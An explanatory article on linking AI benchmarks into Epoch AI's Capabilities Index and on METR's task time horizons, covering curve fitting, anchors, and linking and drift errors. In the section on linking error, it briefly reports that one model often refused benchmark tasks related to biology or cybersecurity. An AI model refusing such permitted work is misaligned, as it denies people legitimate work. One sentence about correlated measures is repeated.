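# Keeping AI capability measures usable as models improve: linked benchmark indices and longer agent tasks

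## Why capability measures run out, and two ways to extend them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to an AI model to measure what it can do. The score is usually the share that the model gets right. Researchers give every model the same set, so people can use the scores to compare models from different companies and years. Scores over time are also the most common evidence of how fast AI is improving.

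Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to its maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them.

Scores on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to international law, more than doubled in about five years, and around 2025 AI companies stopped reporting them. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the best model in 2020, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. The next two years brought smaller gains, to 88.7% with GPT-4o and then 90.2% with GPT-4.1.

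GPT-4.1's score of 90.2% on MMLU leaves very little room for improvement. Random guessing earns 25%, and about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which puts the practical ceiling near 93%. GPT-4.1's score is therefore about 96% of the way from guessing to that ceiling.

### The curve behind a score

Scores rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as models improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with a logistic curve:

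score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. A benchmark's difficulty is the ability at which a model's expected score is 50%. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 93%, as on MMLU, the expected score at that point is 59% instead. The slope, α, sets how quickly the expected score changes with ability. It depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, models go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a small range of ability, and the curve is steep.

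The formula is close to one from item response theory, the statistics of educational testing. An exam board that gives pupils different papers cannot compare their raw marks, because one paper may be harder. Item response theory treats each answer as depending on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Questions that only strong pupils get right receive a high difficulty estimate, and pupils who get them right receive a high ability estimate. Only the difference between ability and difficulty enters the formula, so somebody has to choose the scale's zero and unit. Ho and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole benchmarks, using average scores, because results on individual questions are not available for many of them.

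The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI maintains, uses this curve. Epoch AI fixed the index's zero and unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The steeper the curve, the more a benchmark reveals about ability. The gradient is α·p(1 − p), where p is the score as a fraction and α is the benchmark's slope parameter. It is largest at a score of 50% and shrinks towards zero at both ends. The table below uses an α of 0.21 per index point, a plausible middle value between two implied by scores that Epoch AI publishes. Comparing Llama 2-7B with GPT-4 gives about 0.15 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and comparing GPT-4o with GPT-5 gives about 0.25 for OTIS Mock AIME, a competition mathematics test.

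| Score | Ability above the benchmark's difficulty (index points) | Change in score per index point (percentage points) | Error in ability from one percentage point of noise (index points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5.25 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 5.2 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 10.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 97% | 16.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 21.9 | 0.2 | 4.8 |

When a model scores 50% on a benchmark, one more index point of ability raises its score by 5.25 percentage points. At 97%, the gain is only 0.6 points, so the same scoring noise causes about nine times as much error in the ability estimate.

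This slightly overstates the effect of luck. If a model's answers are independent draws, the random error in its score shrinks near the ceiling, and at 97% is about a third of what it is at 50%. On a test of 500 questions, luck alone would cause an error in estimated ability of about 0.4 index points at 50% and 1.2 at 97%, which is three times as much rather than nine. But errors from mistakes in the answer key, or from differences in how two laboratories set up the test, may not shrink near the ceiling.

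A better-designed benchmark could avoid the problem only by giving up precision. The expected score climbs from 10% to 90% over an ability range of 4.4/α, so halving the slope doubles the range but also halves how much the score changes per index point in the middle. With a slope of 0.21, the range is 21 index points. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models were improving each year by about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which is 13 points on the ECI. At that pace, the best models cross the whole range in about nineteen months, within Epoch AI's one to three years.

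### Losing the ranking and losing the trend

Saturation does two kinds of damage, and a harder test repairs only one of them.

The more obvious problem is that scores near a test's ceiling don't rank models reliably. Epoch AI's data include four models that scored between 90% and 92% on GSM8K, although their index values run from 120 to 126. In the middle of the test's range, a gap of six index points would correspond to a difference of more than twenty percentage points. The scores also put some of the models in the wrong order. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the weakest of the four on the index, scored 91%, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which is more than two index points stronger, scored 90%.

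A benchmark also fails to distinguish models when they all score near zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Medium 3 are about seven index points apart, but both scored 0%, to the nearest percent, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On the easier OTIS Mock AIME, they scored 4% and 32%, respectively.

Raw scores also distort the trend, and this starts well before they stop ranking models correctly. Suppose that each new model is exactly five index points better than the last, and that the first one scores 50%. With a slope of 0.21, the next four score 74%, 89%, 96% and 98.5%. The gains shrink from 24 percentage points to under three, so a plot of the raw scores would show progress nearly stopping when it had not slowed at all. Near the floor, steady progress looks like acceleration instead.

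Running the curve backwards, from score to ability, can undo this in the middle of the range, but near the top the result depends heavily on the benchmark's exact ceiling. If the ceiling is 100%, a score of 97% puts a model 16.6 index points above the benchmark's difficulty. If 2% of the questions are broken and the ceiling is 98%, the same score puts it 21.8 points above. That 5.2-point difference is a quarter of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

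A harder test immediately makes it possible to rank models again. In early 2025, a group that included Dan Hendrycks, the lead author of MMLU, released Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model at the time scored 13.4%. By April 2026, Lee reports, Google's Gemini 3.1 led with 44.7%. GPT-3 got almost exactly the same score on MMLU in 2020, though nobody thinks the two models are equally capable. Humanity's Last Exam can rank the models of 2026, but its scores aren't comparable with MMLU scores, so they don't measure how much more capable Gemini 3.1 is than GPT-3.

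Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes a more radical version of this complaint. To say that AI progress is speeding up or slowing down, we need an interval scale, on which every unit stands for the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius stands for the same difference in temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, because each one measures something related to capability rather than capability itself. He accepts that benchmark scores can support a rough ordering of models, but argues that they cannot show how much better one model is than another.

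Lewis seems right that neither of the methods below can escape this entirely. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear "in theory", and warns that other things people care about may not be linear in it. But to extend a series, a scale only has to give a model measured on this year's tests about the value it would have got on the old ones, had they still been able to measure it. Such a scale can show whether models are still improving, even if its units are uneven.

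### Placing a new test on an old scale

So a new test needs a difficulty rating on the existing scale. The two main ways to get one use quite different evidence.

A stitched index is a single ability scale fitted to many benchmarks at once. It places a new benchmark on the scale through common models, which have scores on both the new benchmark and an older one. If models of known ability score 30% on the new benchmark, its difficulty must be somewhat above their ability. Ho and colleagues published this method in 2025. Three of them were at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work. The ECI applies the method to data that Epoch AI keeps updating.

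Epoch AI's 2025 data on three mathematics tests show how the links work. No model in the data has a score on both GSM8K, the easiest test, and FrontierMath, the hardest, so the two can't be compared directly. But many models took both FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, and five took both OTIS Mock AIME and GSM8K. Those five are enough to link GSM8K to FrontierMath, though they are not ideal. They scored between 82% and 92% on GSM8K and between 1% and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME. These scores fall on the flatter parts of both curves, where a score gives the least information about ability. The full index had 39 benchmarks at the time, so it did not have to rely on this one link.

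METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, took the other approach in March 2025. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model is expected to complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took people anywhere from about a second to many hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

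The formula is nearly the same as before:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here h is the model's time horizon, t is the time the task takes a person, and β is the slope. The logarithm of h represents ability, and the logarithm of t represents difficulty. In a stitched index, statisticians have to estimate difficulty from the models' scores. METR instead bases it on the time a person takes, which is measured for some tasks and estimated by an expert for others, so it does not depend on how any model performs.

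A time horizon therefore needs no common models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that each model's fit is independent of the others. A new task that takes a skilled person forty hours goes on the scale at forty hours, even if every model so far has failed it. A stitched index cannot place a new benchmark on which every model scores zero, because the scores show that the benchmark is too hard for those models but give no upper limit on its difficulty.

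Measuring difficulty by human time assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for models. This holds up well on average, but much less well for individual tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation in average success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If human time captured all of the difficulty, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. Model results also play no part in setting a task's length, so they cannot correct a length that is wrong. A stitched index derives difficulty from the models' results, but its scores have no meaning outside the scale, whereas most people have some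 idea of what an eight-hour task is.

The two measures agree fairly well for models that have both. Ho and colleagues used their ability estimates to predict the logarithm of the time horizon and got an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. I would not give this result too much weight, since any two measures that rise steadily with each generation of models will be strongly correlated.

This is weaker support than it sounds, since any two measures that rise with each generation of models will be strongly correlated.

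A set of tasks can still saturate when their difficulty is measured by how long people take. On an ordinary benchmark, scores bunch up near the maximum score. A time horizon has no maximum, but its error range widens sharply once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, because little evidence remains of where the model's limit lies. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who had joined METR before writing *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, concedes in it that ability levels are very hard to tell apart in that range. METR had already expanded its original task suite (TH1) into TH1.1 in January 2026, but by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even with the larger suite. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026)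 reported results on a harder set of tasks, TH2, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

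## Linking a new benchmark into an ability index

To add a benchmark to the ECI, Epoch AI collects scores on it from models already on the scale. It then re-estimates every model's ability, and every benchmark's difficulty and slope, in a single calculation. This gives only relative positions, so Epoch AI converts them to index points using two anchor models with fixed values, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

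### Choosing the benchmark and collecting scores

A benchmark's scores must run from 0 to 1 because the curve relating score to ability has those limits. This rules out WebDev Arena, where people vote for the better of two web apps. Each model's Elo rating there depends on its wins and losses against other models and has no upper or lower limit. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, according to its *FAQ*. It also includes older and easier ones to widen the range of difficulty the index covers. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives a total of 41 benchmarks.

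Epoch AI runs some of the benchmarks itself, with the same setup for every model. These make good links because most of them are run on many of the same models. Other scores come from independent leaderboards or developers' own reports. Developers may publish only their most flattering results, and Epoch AI relies on its own runs and the leaderboards to offset this, since both include poor scores as well as good ones.

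When a model had several scores on the same benchmark, Ho and colleagues, who built the first version of the index, kept the highest. They left out agents built for a single benchmark, such as the many designed for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Such an agent rarely has scores on other benchmarks, so it does little to link them, and its one high score would exaggerate its general ability.

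Because the index uses average scores, MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions count as a single score, just as a far shorter test does. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would therefore double its weight, even though the underlying answers would be the same.

### A link worked by hand

Suppose two models on the scale take a new benchmark. The model at 140 scores 20% and the model at 150 scores 50%. A benchmark's difficulty equals the ability of a model that scores 50% on it, so D = 150.

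The slope comes from running the logistic curve backwards:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α(C − D)

For the weaker model, p is 0.2 and the left side is ln(0.25), or −1.386. That model is 10 points below the benchmark's difficulty, so −1.386 = α × (−10), and α = 0.139 per index point.

A new model then scores 80% on the benchmark. The left side is ln(4), or 1.386. Dividing by 0.139 gives 10 points above the difficulty, so the new model's ability is 160. This estimate doesn't require running the model on any of the old benchmarks, on which it might have scored close to 100%.

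Neither common model scored above 50%, so the new model's index value depends on the assumed shape of the upper half of the curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores left out of the fit about as well as the logistic curve did. In this example, a straight line through the two scores rises by three percentage points per index point. A score of 80% corresponds to an index value of 160 on both the line and the logistic curve, but a score of 95% corresponds to 165 on the line and 171 on the curve.

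In Epoch AI's published data, GPT-5 nano had an index value of 138.8 and scored 8% on FrontierMath, while GPT-5 mini had an index value of 142.0 and scored 19%. Applied to these two models alone, the same arithmetic would give FrontierMath a slope of 0.31 and a difficulty of 146.6. If GPT-5 nano had scored 10% instead, the slope would be 0.24 and the difficulty 148.1. With only two common models, there is no way to detect an error in either score, because a curve with two unknowns passes exactly through any two such scores.

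### Fitting everything together

A third common model's score will usually differ from what the curve predicts. For example, a model at 145 on the index might score 40% on the new benchmark when the curve predicts 33%. The curve may be slightly wrong, the model's ability may be slightly above 145, or the higher score may be due to luck.

When a new benchmark is added, Epoch AI re-estimates every ability, difficulty and slope to best fit all the scores together, rather than keeping the old abilities fixed and estimating only the new benchmark's difficulty and slope. This is why, as Epoch AI warns, a model's value may shift slightly even when its own scores have not changed. For example, a score of 40% on the new benchmark corresponds to an ability of 147.1. If a model with that score already had seven others that each corresponded to an ability of 145, and all eight counted equally, its estimate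 would rise from 145 to about 145.3. The estimated difficulty of the seven older benchmarks would then rise very slightly, because the same scores would now belong to a model with a higher estimated ability. This would in turn raise the estimates for other models tested on those benchmarks.

I think this is the right choice, because the old ability values were only estimates and a new test adds evidence. But it also makes every published value provisional, so two ECI values from different dates may not be comparable, even for the same model.

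The calculation uses only benchmark scores. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, it makes no assumptions about how ability relates to a model's release date, developer or computing power. A steady rise in the index over the years would therefore not come from an assumption that ability grows with time, though it may still depend on which benchmarks Epoch AI chose.

The method assumes that each model has a single ability that applies to every benchmark. Because every curve rises with ability, a model with a higher index value should have a higher expected score on every benchmark, but real models don't always follow this pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified and fall short on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Several Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. A new coding benchmark whose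 first scores came mostly from Claude models would therefore look easier than it is. Still, a single ability per model predicts performance fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average R² between predicted and actual scores was 0.81.

Estimating more abilities per model would fit the data better but create other problems. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of the index with four abilities, including scientific knowledge and agentic skill, that also places groups of humans on the scales. Four of its ten runs settled on a second solution that placed the human groups differently, which shifted by months or years the dates at which models overtake those groups.

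### Why the zero and unit need a convention

Only the product α(C − D) affects the predicted scores. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves C − D unchanged. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the product unchanged.

In the worked example, the new model has an ability of 160, the benchmark has a difficulty of 150, and the slope is 0.139, which gives a predicted score of 80%. Changing these numbers to 260, 250 and 0.139, or to 320, 300 and 0.0693, gives the same score. No amount of data can show which set is correct, so somebody has to choose one number to fix the zero and another to fix the unit, much as the Celsius scale once used the freezing and boiling points of water.

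Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. When they tried other reference benchmarks, the results changed very little. They concede that an ability of 2.65 is hard to interpret on such a scale, and suggest describing differences by comparison with familiar models instead. The ECI does this by defining 20 index points as the difference in ability between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

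### The first version: least squares

Ho and colleagues fitted their first version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. The average model had about seven scores. They dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because a looser rule produced more models with implausibly high or low ability estimates.

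They estimated 253 numbers from these scores: an ability for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark except WinoGrande, whose two values they had already set. They used regularised least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for large values. The penalty helps to stop a benchmark with few scores from getting an extreme difficulty or slope. The calculation took several seconds at most. When they tested the curve on scores left out of the fit, its typical error was about ten percentage points.

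Their results also show roughly how much values shift as the data change. On the WinoGrande scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. If that gap of 0.84 equals 20 index points, one unit on the WinoGrande scale equals 23.8 index points. The last column of the table gives values Epoch AI published in September 2026, with the two anchors at their defined values.

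| Model | Ability on the WinoGrande scale, 2025 | Converted to index points | Index value, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 130 | 130 |
| o1-mini | 2.16 | 138.3 | 136.6 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 141.2 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 146.7 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 |

The order is the same and no model moved by as much as two points, but the gap between o1-mini and o1 grew from 2.9 points to 6.0. Different reasoning settings, rather than new data, may explain some of the increase. Either way, small gaps between models seem much less stable than the overall scale.

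### The 2026 version: a Bayesian model

In 2026 Epoch AI replaced least squares with a Bayesian model. Barry (2026) reports in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models. The new method still uses a logistic curve and a single ability per model.

Least squares produces one best set of values. A Bayesian fit starts from a wide range of possible values, called the prior, and produces many plausible sets, drawing each in proportion to how well it accounts for the scores. Epoch AI's standard run produces 4,000 sets, each with an ability for every model and a difficulty and slope for every benchmark. A model's published value is its average ability across the sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5%.

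The intervals are probably the biggest improvement. Ho and colleagues had drawn their error bars by moving one model's ability until the fit became 5% worse. Those bars show which estimates the data constrain most, but the 5% threshold is arbitrary and does not correspond to any particular probability.

#### Noise in the scores

A Bayesian fit needs a rule for how far actual scores are likely to fall from their expected values. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1, and sets its spread as follows:

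standard deviation of a score = 2s√(μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the expected score and s is the standard deviation of the benchmark's noise when the expected score is 50%. If s is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation falls to 6 points at an expected score of 90% and 2 points at 99%. The fit estimates s separately for each benchmark, so a benchmark with erratic results has less influence on the models' estimated abilities. Least squares gave a gap of five percentage points the same weight on every benchmark and at every score.

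This rule makes high scores more informative than they would be under constant noise. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* gives an example with constant noise, using the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A score of 50% puts a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75, and 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4. Under Epoch AI's rule, the noise at 95% is less than half the noise at 50%, so the 4-point error would shrink to about 1.7.

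Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how much of the noise comes from luck, which shrinks near the ceiling, and how much comes from mistakes in the answer key, which may not shrink. Suppose a strong model should score 99% but gets 93% because of bad questions. With s at 10 points, that six-point gap is three standard deviations, and the fit can accommodate it only by lowering the model's ability or changing the benchmark's curve or noise. Least squares would treat it like any other six-point gap. The new method therefore seems more vulnerable to answer-key errors near the ceiling, unless Epoch AI first adjusts the scores for them.

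Perfect scores cause a different problem. Epoch AI's beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI replaces these with 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reported that the index depends noticeably on this choice. In a rough calculation for a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and noise of 10 points, a model whose only score is 99.9% has a best-fitting ability about 21 index points above the benchmark's difficulty. Replacing 100% with 99.99% instead would raise this to about 23, even though the model's answers are the same. Scores on other benchmarks would reduce the effect. Least squares avoided the problem because it could use a score of 100% unchanged.

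#### What the prior adds

The prior for abilities and difficulties is flat over a very wide range, so it does not favour small values as the old penalty did. For slopes, the fit estimates how much they typically vary between benchmarks and uses this when a benchmark has few scores. In the worked example, two scores fixed the slope at exactly 0.139. A Bayesian fit would treat those scores as weak evidence and move the slope towards a typical value. This would also change the newcomer's value of 160, and the interval around that value would reflect the uncertainty about the slope.

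#### Which models qualify

Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9. A model that qualifies keeps all its scores, including those near 0 or 1. Under the 2025 rule, any four scores were enough, so a model with 97% on six easy benchmarks would have qualified, but now it would not.

One score is too few to place a new model precisely, as the worked example shows. If noise is 10 percentage points at mid-scale, a score near 80% has a standard deviation of 8 points. The curve rises by 2.2 percentage points per index point near that score, so the new model's value of 160 could easily be off by 3.6 index points, even if the benchmark's difficulty and slope were known perfectly. Four equally informative scores with independent errors would halve that error to 1.8 index points.

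#### How the anchors affect the intervals

Epoch AI rescales each of the 4,000 sets separately so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Neither anchor has an interval because its score is the same in every set, but the anchors' abilities are still uncertain. Any uncertainty about the gap between them becomes uncertainty about the other models' scores, and it grows with distance from the anchors.

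In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record value of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Suppose that new scores widened the underlying gap between the two anchors by 5%, while Claude Fable 5.2 stayed the same distance above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The anchors would still be 20 points apart by definition, so each index point would stand for slightly more ability. Claude Fable 5.2 would fall to 171.9 without any change in its own results. A model at 140 would fall only to 139.5.

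Intervals can also mislead when people use them to compare two models. In Epoch AI's September values, o1 is at 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7, and the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro is at 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. The overlap does not settle whether Gemini 2.5 Pro is better, because if both models took a benchmark whose difficulty is slightly wrong, the error moves both values in the same direction and largely cancels out of the gap. With the Bayesian model, one can count in how many of the 4,000 sets Gemini 2.5 Pro has the higher ability.

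### A scale with no maximum

The logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it, so even a very high ability has an expected score slightly below the maximum. A harder benchmark can always be placed above the existing ones on the scale, and a better model above that benchmark. Epoch AI therefore states that there is no highest possible ECI. Its prior does set an upper limit, but its published slopes suggest that this limit is hundreds of index points above the average benchmark.

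Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* called the index "saturation-proof" at its launch. The scale itself is, but measuring a model near the top still requires benchmarks that it has not mastered. Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, which tests machine-learning code on unusual problems, the same difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so a model is expected to pass 90% on it at an index value of about 156. WeirdML has a much gentler slope of 0.08, so it remains useful until about 173, when a model is expected to pass 90%. A model at 174 would be expected to score above 90% on both, and neither score would count towards the four it needs to get an index value. It would have to be tested on four harder benchmarks.

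## Checking how far a link can be trusted

Linking error is the error in a new benchmark's place on the scale. It affects every model whose value comes mainly from that benchmark, and rerunning those models does not reduce it. It has several causes, most of which can be recognised from the data.

### Noisy scores from the common models

In the worked example above, common models at 140 and 150 scored 20% and 50% on a new benchmark, which put a new model that scored 80% at 160. Suppose the stronger common model had scored 45% through bad luck. The slope would fall from 0.139 to 0.119, the difficulty would rise from 150 to 151.7, and the new model's estimate would rise to 163.4, even though its answers were the same.

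A wrong slope causes a larger error the further a newcomer's score is from the common models' scores. Here, a newcomer that scored 50% would be placed 1.7 points too high and one that scored 90% would be placed 4.4 points too high, so the gap between them would also be too wide. An error that affects both common models equally changes the result much less. If both had scored five percentage points too low, the steeper slope would almost cancel the higher difficulty, and the newcomer that scored 80% would be placed at 160.3.

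With only two common models, linking error can easily be larger than the error from the newcomer's own score. If noise is 10 percentage points at mid-scale, the two link scores contribute a standard error of roughly 7 index points to the newcomer's value, while its own score contributes about 3.6.

Besides luck, a score can depend on how refused tasks are counted. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model often refused tasks related to biology or cybersecurity, so older Claude models answered in its place. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85% if those answers counted and 79% if they counted as failures. With the slope from the worked example, that is a difference of about 3 index points. On SRE Bench, where older models helped with three-quarters of the tasks, the two scores were 22.9% and 10.7%, a difference of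 6.6 index points, and a longer test would not shrink either gap.

The simplest check is to drop one common model at a time and estimate the benchmark's difficulty again. If the estimate changes a lot when a particular model is dropped, the link depends heavily on that model's score, and someone should find out how the laboratory obtained it. This check needs at least three common models. The range of difficulties from the Bayesian fit shows how uncertain noise makes the estimate, but not whether a laboratory counted refusals sensibly.

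### Links made near the floor

A benchmark hard enough to be worth adding often starts with scores close to zero, which is the worst range for making a link. The table repeats the worked example's arithmetic for common models at 140 and 150 with very low scores.

| Score of the model at 140 | Score of the model at 150 | Estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 195 |
| 2% | 5% | 181 |
| 2% | 6% | 174 |
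| 1% | 5% | 168 |
| 3% | 5% | 205 |

On a 100-question test, each row differs from the 2% and 5% case by a single answer. One more right answer from the stronger model lowers the difficulty by 7 points, and one fewer raises it by 13. Because the upward errors are larger, even luck that is equally likely to go either way raises the average estimate.

Lucky guesses also raise the estimated difficulty. If a model with no relevant ability would still get 1% of the questions right, scores of 2% and 5% imply a difficulty of 172 rather than 181.

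Ho and colleagues warn of this problem in their own results. They think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, because few models do well on these benchmarks and most scores therefore lie on the flat part of the curve. The error bars for these benchmarks are also much wider than for the others.

Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty does little harm while every model fails it, but can inflate the estimated ability of the first model to do well. If the true difficulty is 174 and the index puts it at 181, a model that scores 50% is rated 7 points too high, unless its scores on other benchmarks lower the estimate. Once several models that do well on this benchmark have also been tested on others, the estimated difficulty should fall and the apparent jump in ability should shrink.

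A benchmark's link may be unreliable if its estimated difficulty keeps falling from one update to the next. Refitting without any scores below 10% is a quicker check, although it may leave nothing to fit for a very new benchmark. Epoch AI's requirement of four scores between 10% and 90% doesn't help because it applies to each model, not each benchmark. A model that meets it keeps its near-zero scores, and a new benchmark may have no others.

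### Errors that build up along a chain

When models released years apart have no benchmark in common, they have to be compared through a chain of links. The total error grows faster along the chain if the links' errors are in the same direction.

Over a long chain of links, a small constant bias matters more than a larger random error. Suppose each link has a random error of 2 index points, independent of the others. Some of these errors cancel, so the total grows only as the square root of the number of links, to 4 points after four links and 6 after nine. A constant bias of 1 point per link does not cancel, so it grows to 4 points after four links and 9 after nine.

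Links near the floor may cause such a bias. Another possible cause is that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which Epoch AI says leads the index to overestimate some models. Suppose this makes the common models look one point more able than they are. They then do worse than their index values predict on a new benchmark that nobody has optimised for yet, so that benchmark looks one point too hard. If developers later optimise for it too, the same error occurs at the next link. The size of this effect is unclear, but it would work in the same direction every time.

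Exam boards use the term "scale drift" for the slow movement of a scale that results from such errors. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) borrows exam boards' methods to compare robot-control systems. Test linking uses shared pupils or questions to put different exam papers on one scale. Vertical scaling extends this to papers for different school years, so that a pupil's growth shows up as movement along the scale. Vertical scaling is the closer match to AI benchmarks, since each new test is meant to be harder than the last.

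Specialists in educational testing prefer to fit all the tests together, as the ECI does with benchmarks. Fitting them one after another leaves each link's error in place when the next link is made. A joint fit uses every chain of links between two tests at once, so independent errors in different chains partly cancel, but a bias shared by all the chains remains.

One way to look for drift is to follow a loop of links from a test back to itself. If the difficulty calculated at the end differs from the starting difficulty, some link is wrong. The equivalent for an AI index is to estimate the distance between an easy and a hard benchmark by two separate routes and compare the results. But this check can miss the bias that matters most. If every step up to a harder test is one point too large, every step back down is too large by the same amount, so the errors cancel and the check finds no drift.

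Shorter chains give better protection, and they need benchmarks with gentle slopes. With Epoch AI's published slopes, expected scores on ARC-AGI fall between 10% and 90% only for models with index scores from about 135 to 156. On WeirdML, the range is about 118 to 173. A single benchmark with a slope that gentle can link models from early 2024 directly to nearly the best models of late 2026, if someone runs it on both.

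### Distance from the anchors

Errors in the estimated abilities of the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, move every other model on the scale. If the fit puts GPT-5 one index point too high relative to all the other models, a model at 174 is placed about 2.2 points too low. The same error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet places that model about 1.2 points too high. A one-point error in GPT-5 changes the gap between the anchors by 5%, which is why the stretched gap in the earlier example moved Claude Fable 5.2 by about two points.

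The intervals in Epoch AI's September 2026 data widen with distance from the anchors in both directions. Epoch AI calculated them with the earlier method, refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data.

| Model | Index value | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 96.0 | 85.6 to 103.4 | 17.8 |
| Llama 2-70B | 113.6 | 106.0 to 117.5 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 | 9.3 |
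| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 139.7 to 143.1 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 | 5.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 | 6.4 |

Models also differ in how many informative scores they have, so distance is only part of the explanation. But the pattern matters for the newest models, which are further above GPT-5 than any in the table. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 stood at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names Claude Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the index. If intervals kept widening at the rate they did between GPT-5.1 and Claude Fable 5, the interval at 174 would be about ten points wide, though the Bayesian method may well give a different width.

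Published values for the top models also change. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra at 166, and its November value was three points higher. The switch to the Bayesian method probably explains part of the rise, but Bogaart and colleagues report that it moved models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. New benchmark scores may explain the rest.

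Comparing leading models with each other avoids much of this uncertainty, because an error in the anchors shifts their scores together. Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI has said that it may revisit the anchors. Choosing newer ones would narrow the intervals for recent models and widen those for old ones, which seems reasonable for readers interested mainly in the leading models. It would not change the total amount of evidence about the distance between old and new models.

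### More than one ability

A link assumes that a common model is as able on the new benchmark as on the old ones. Models with uneven skills break this assumption.

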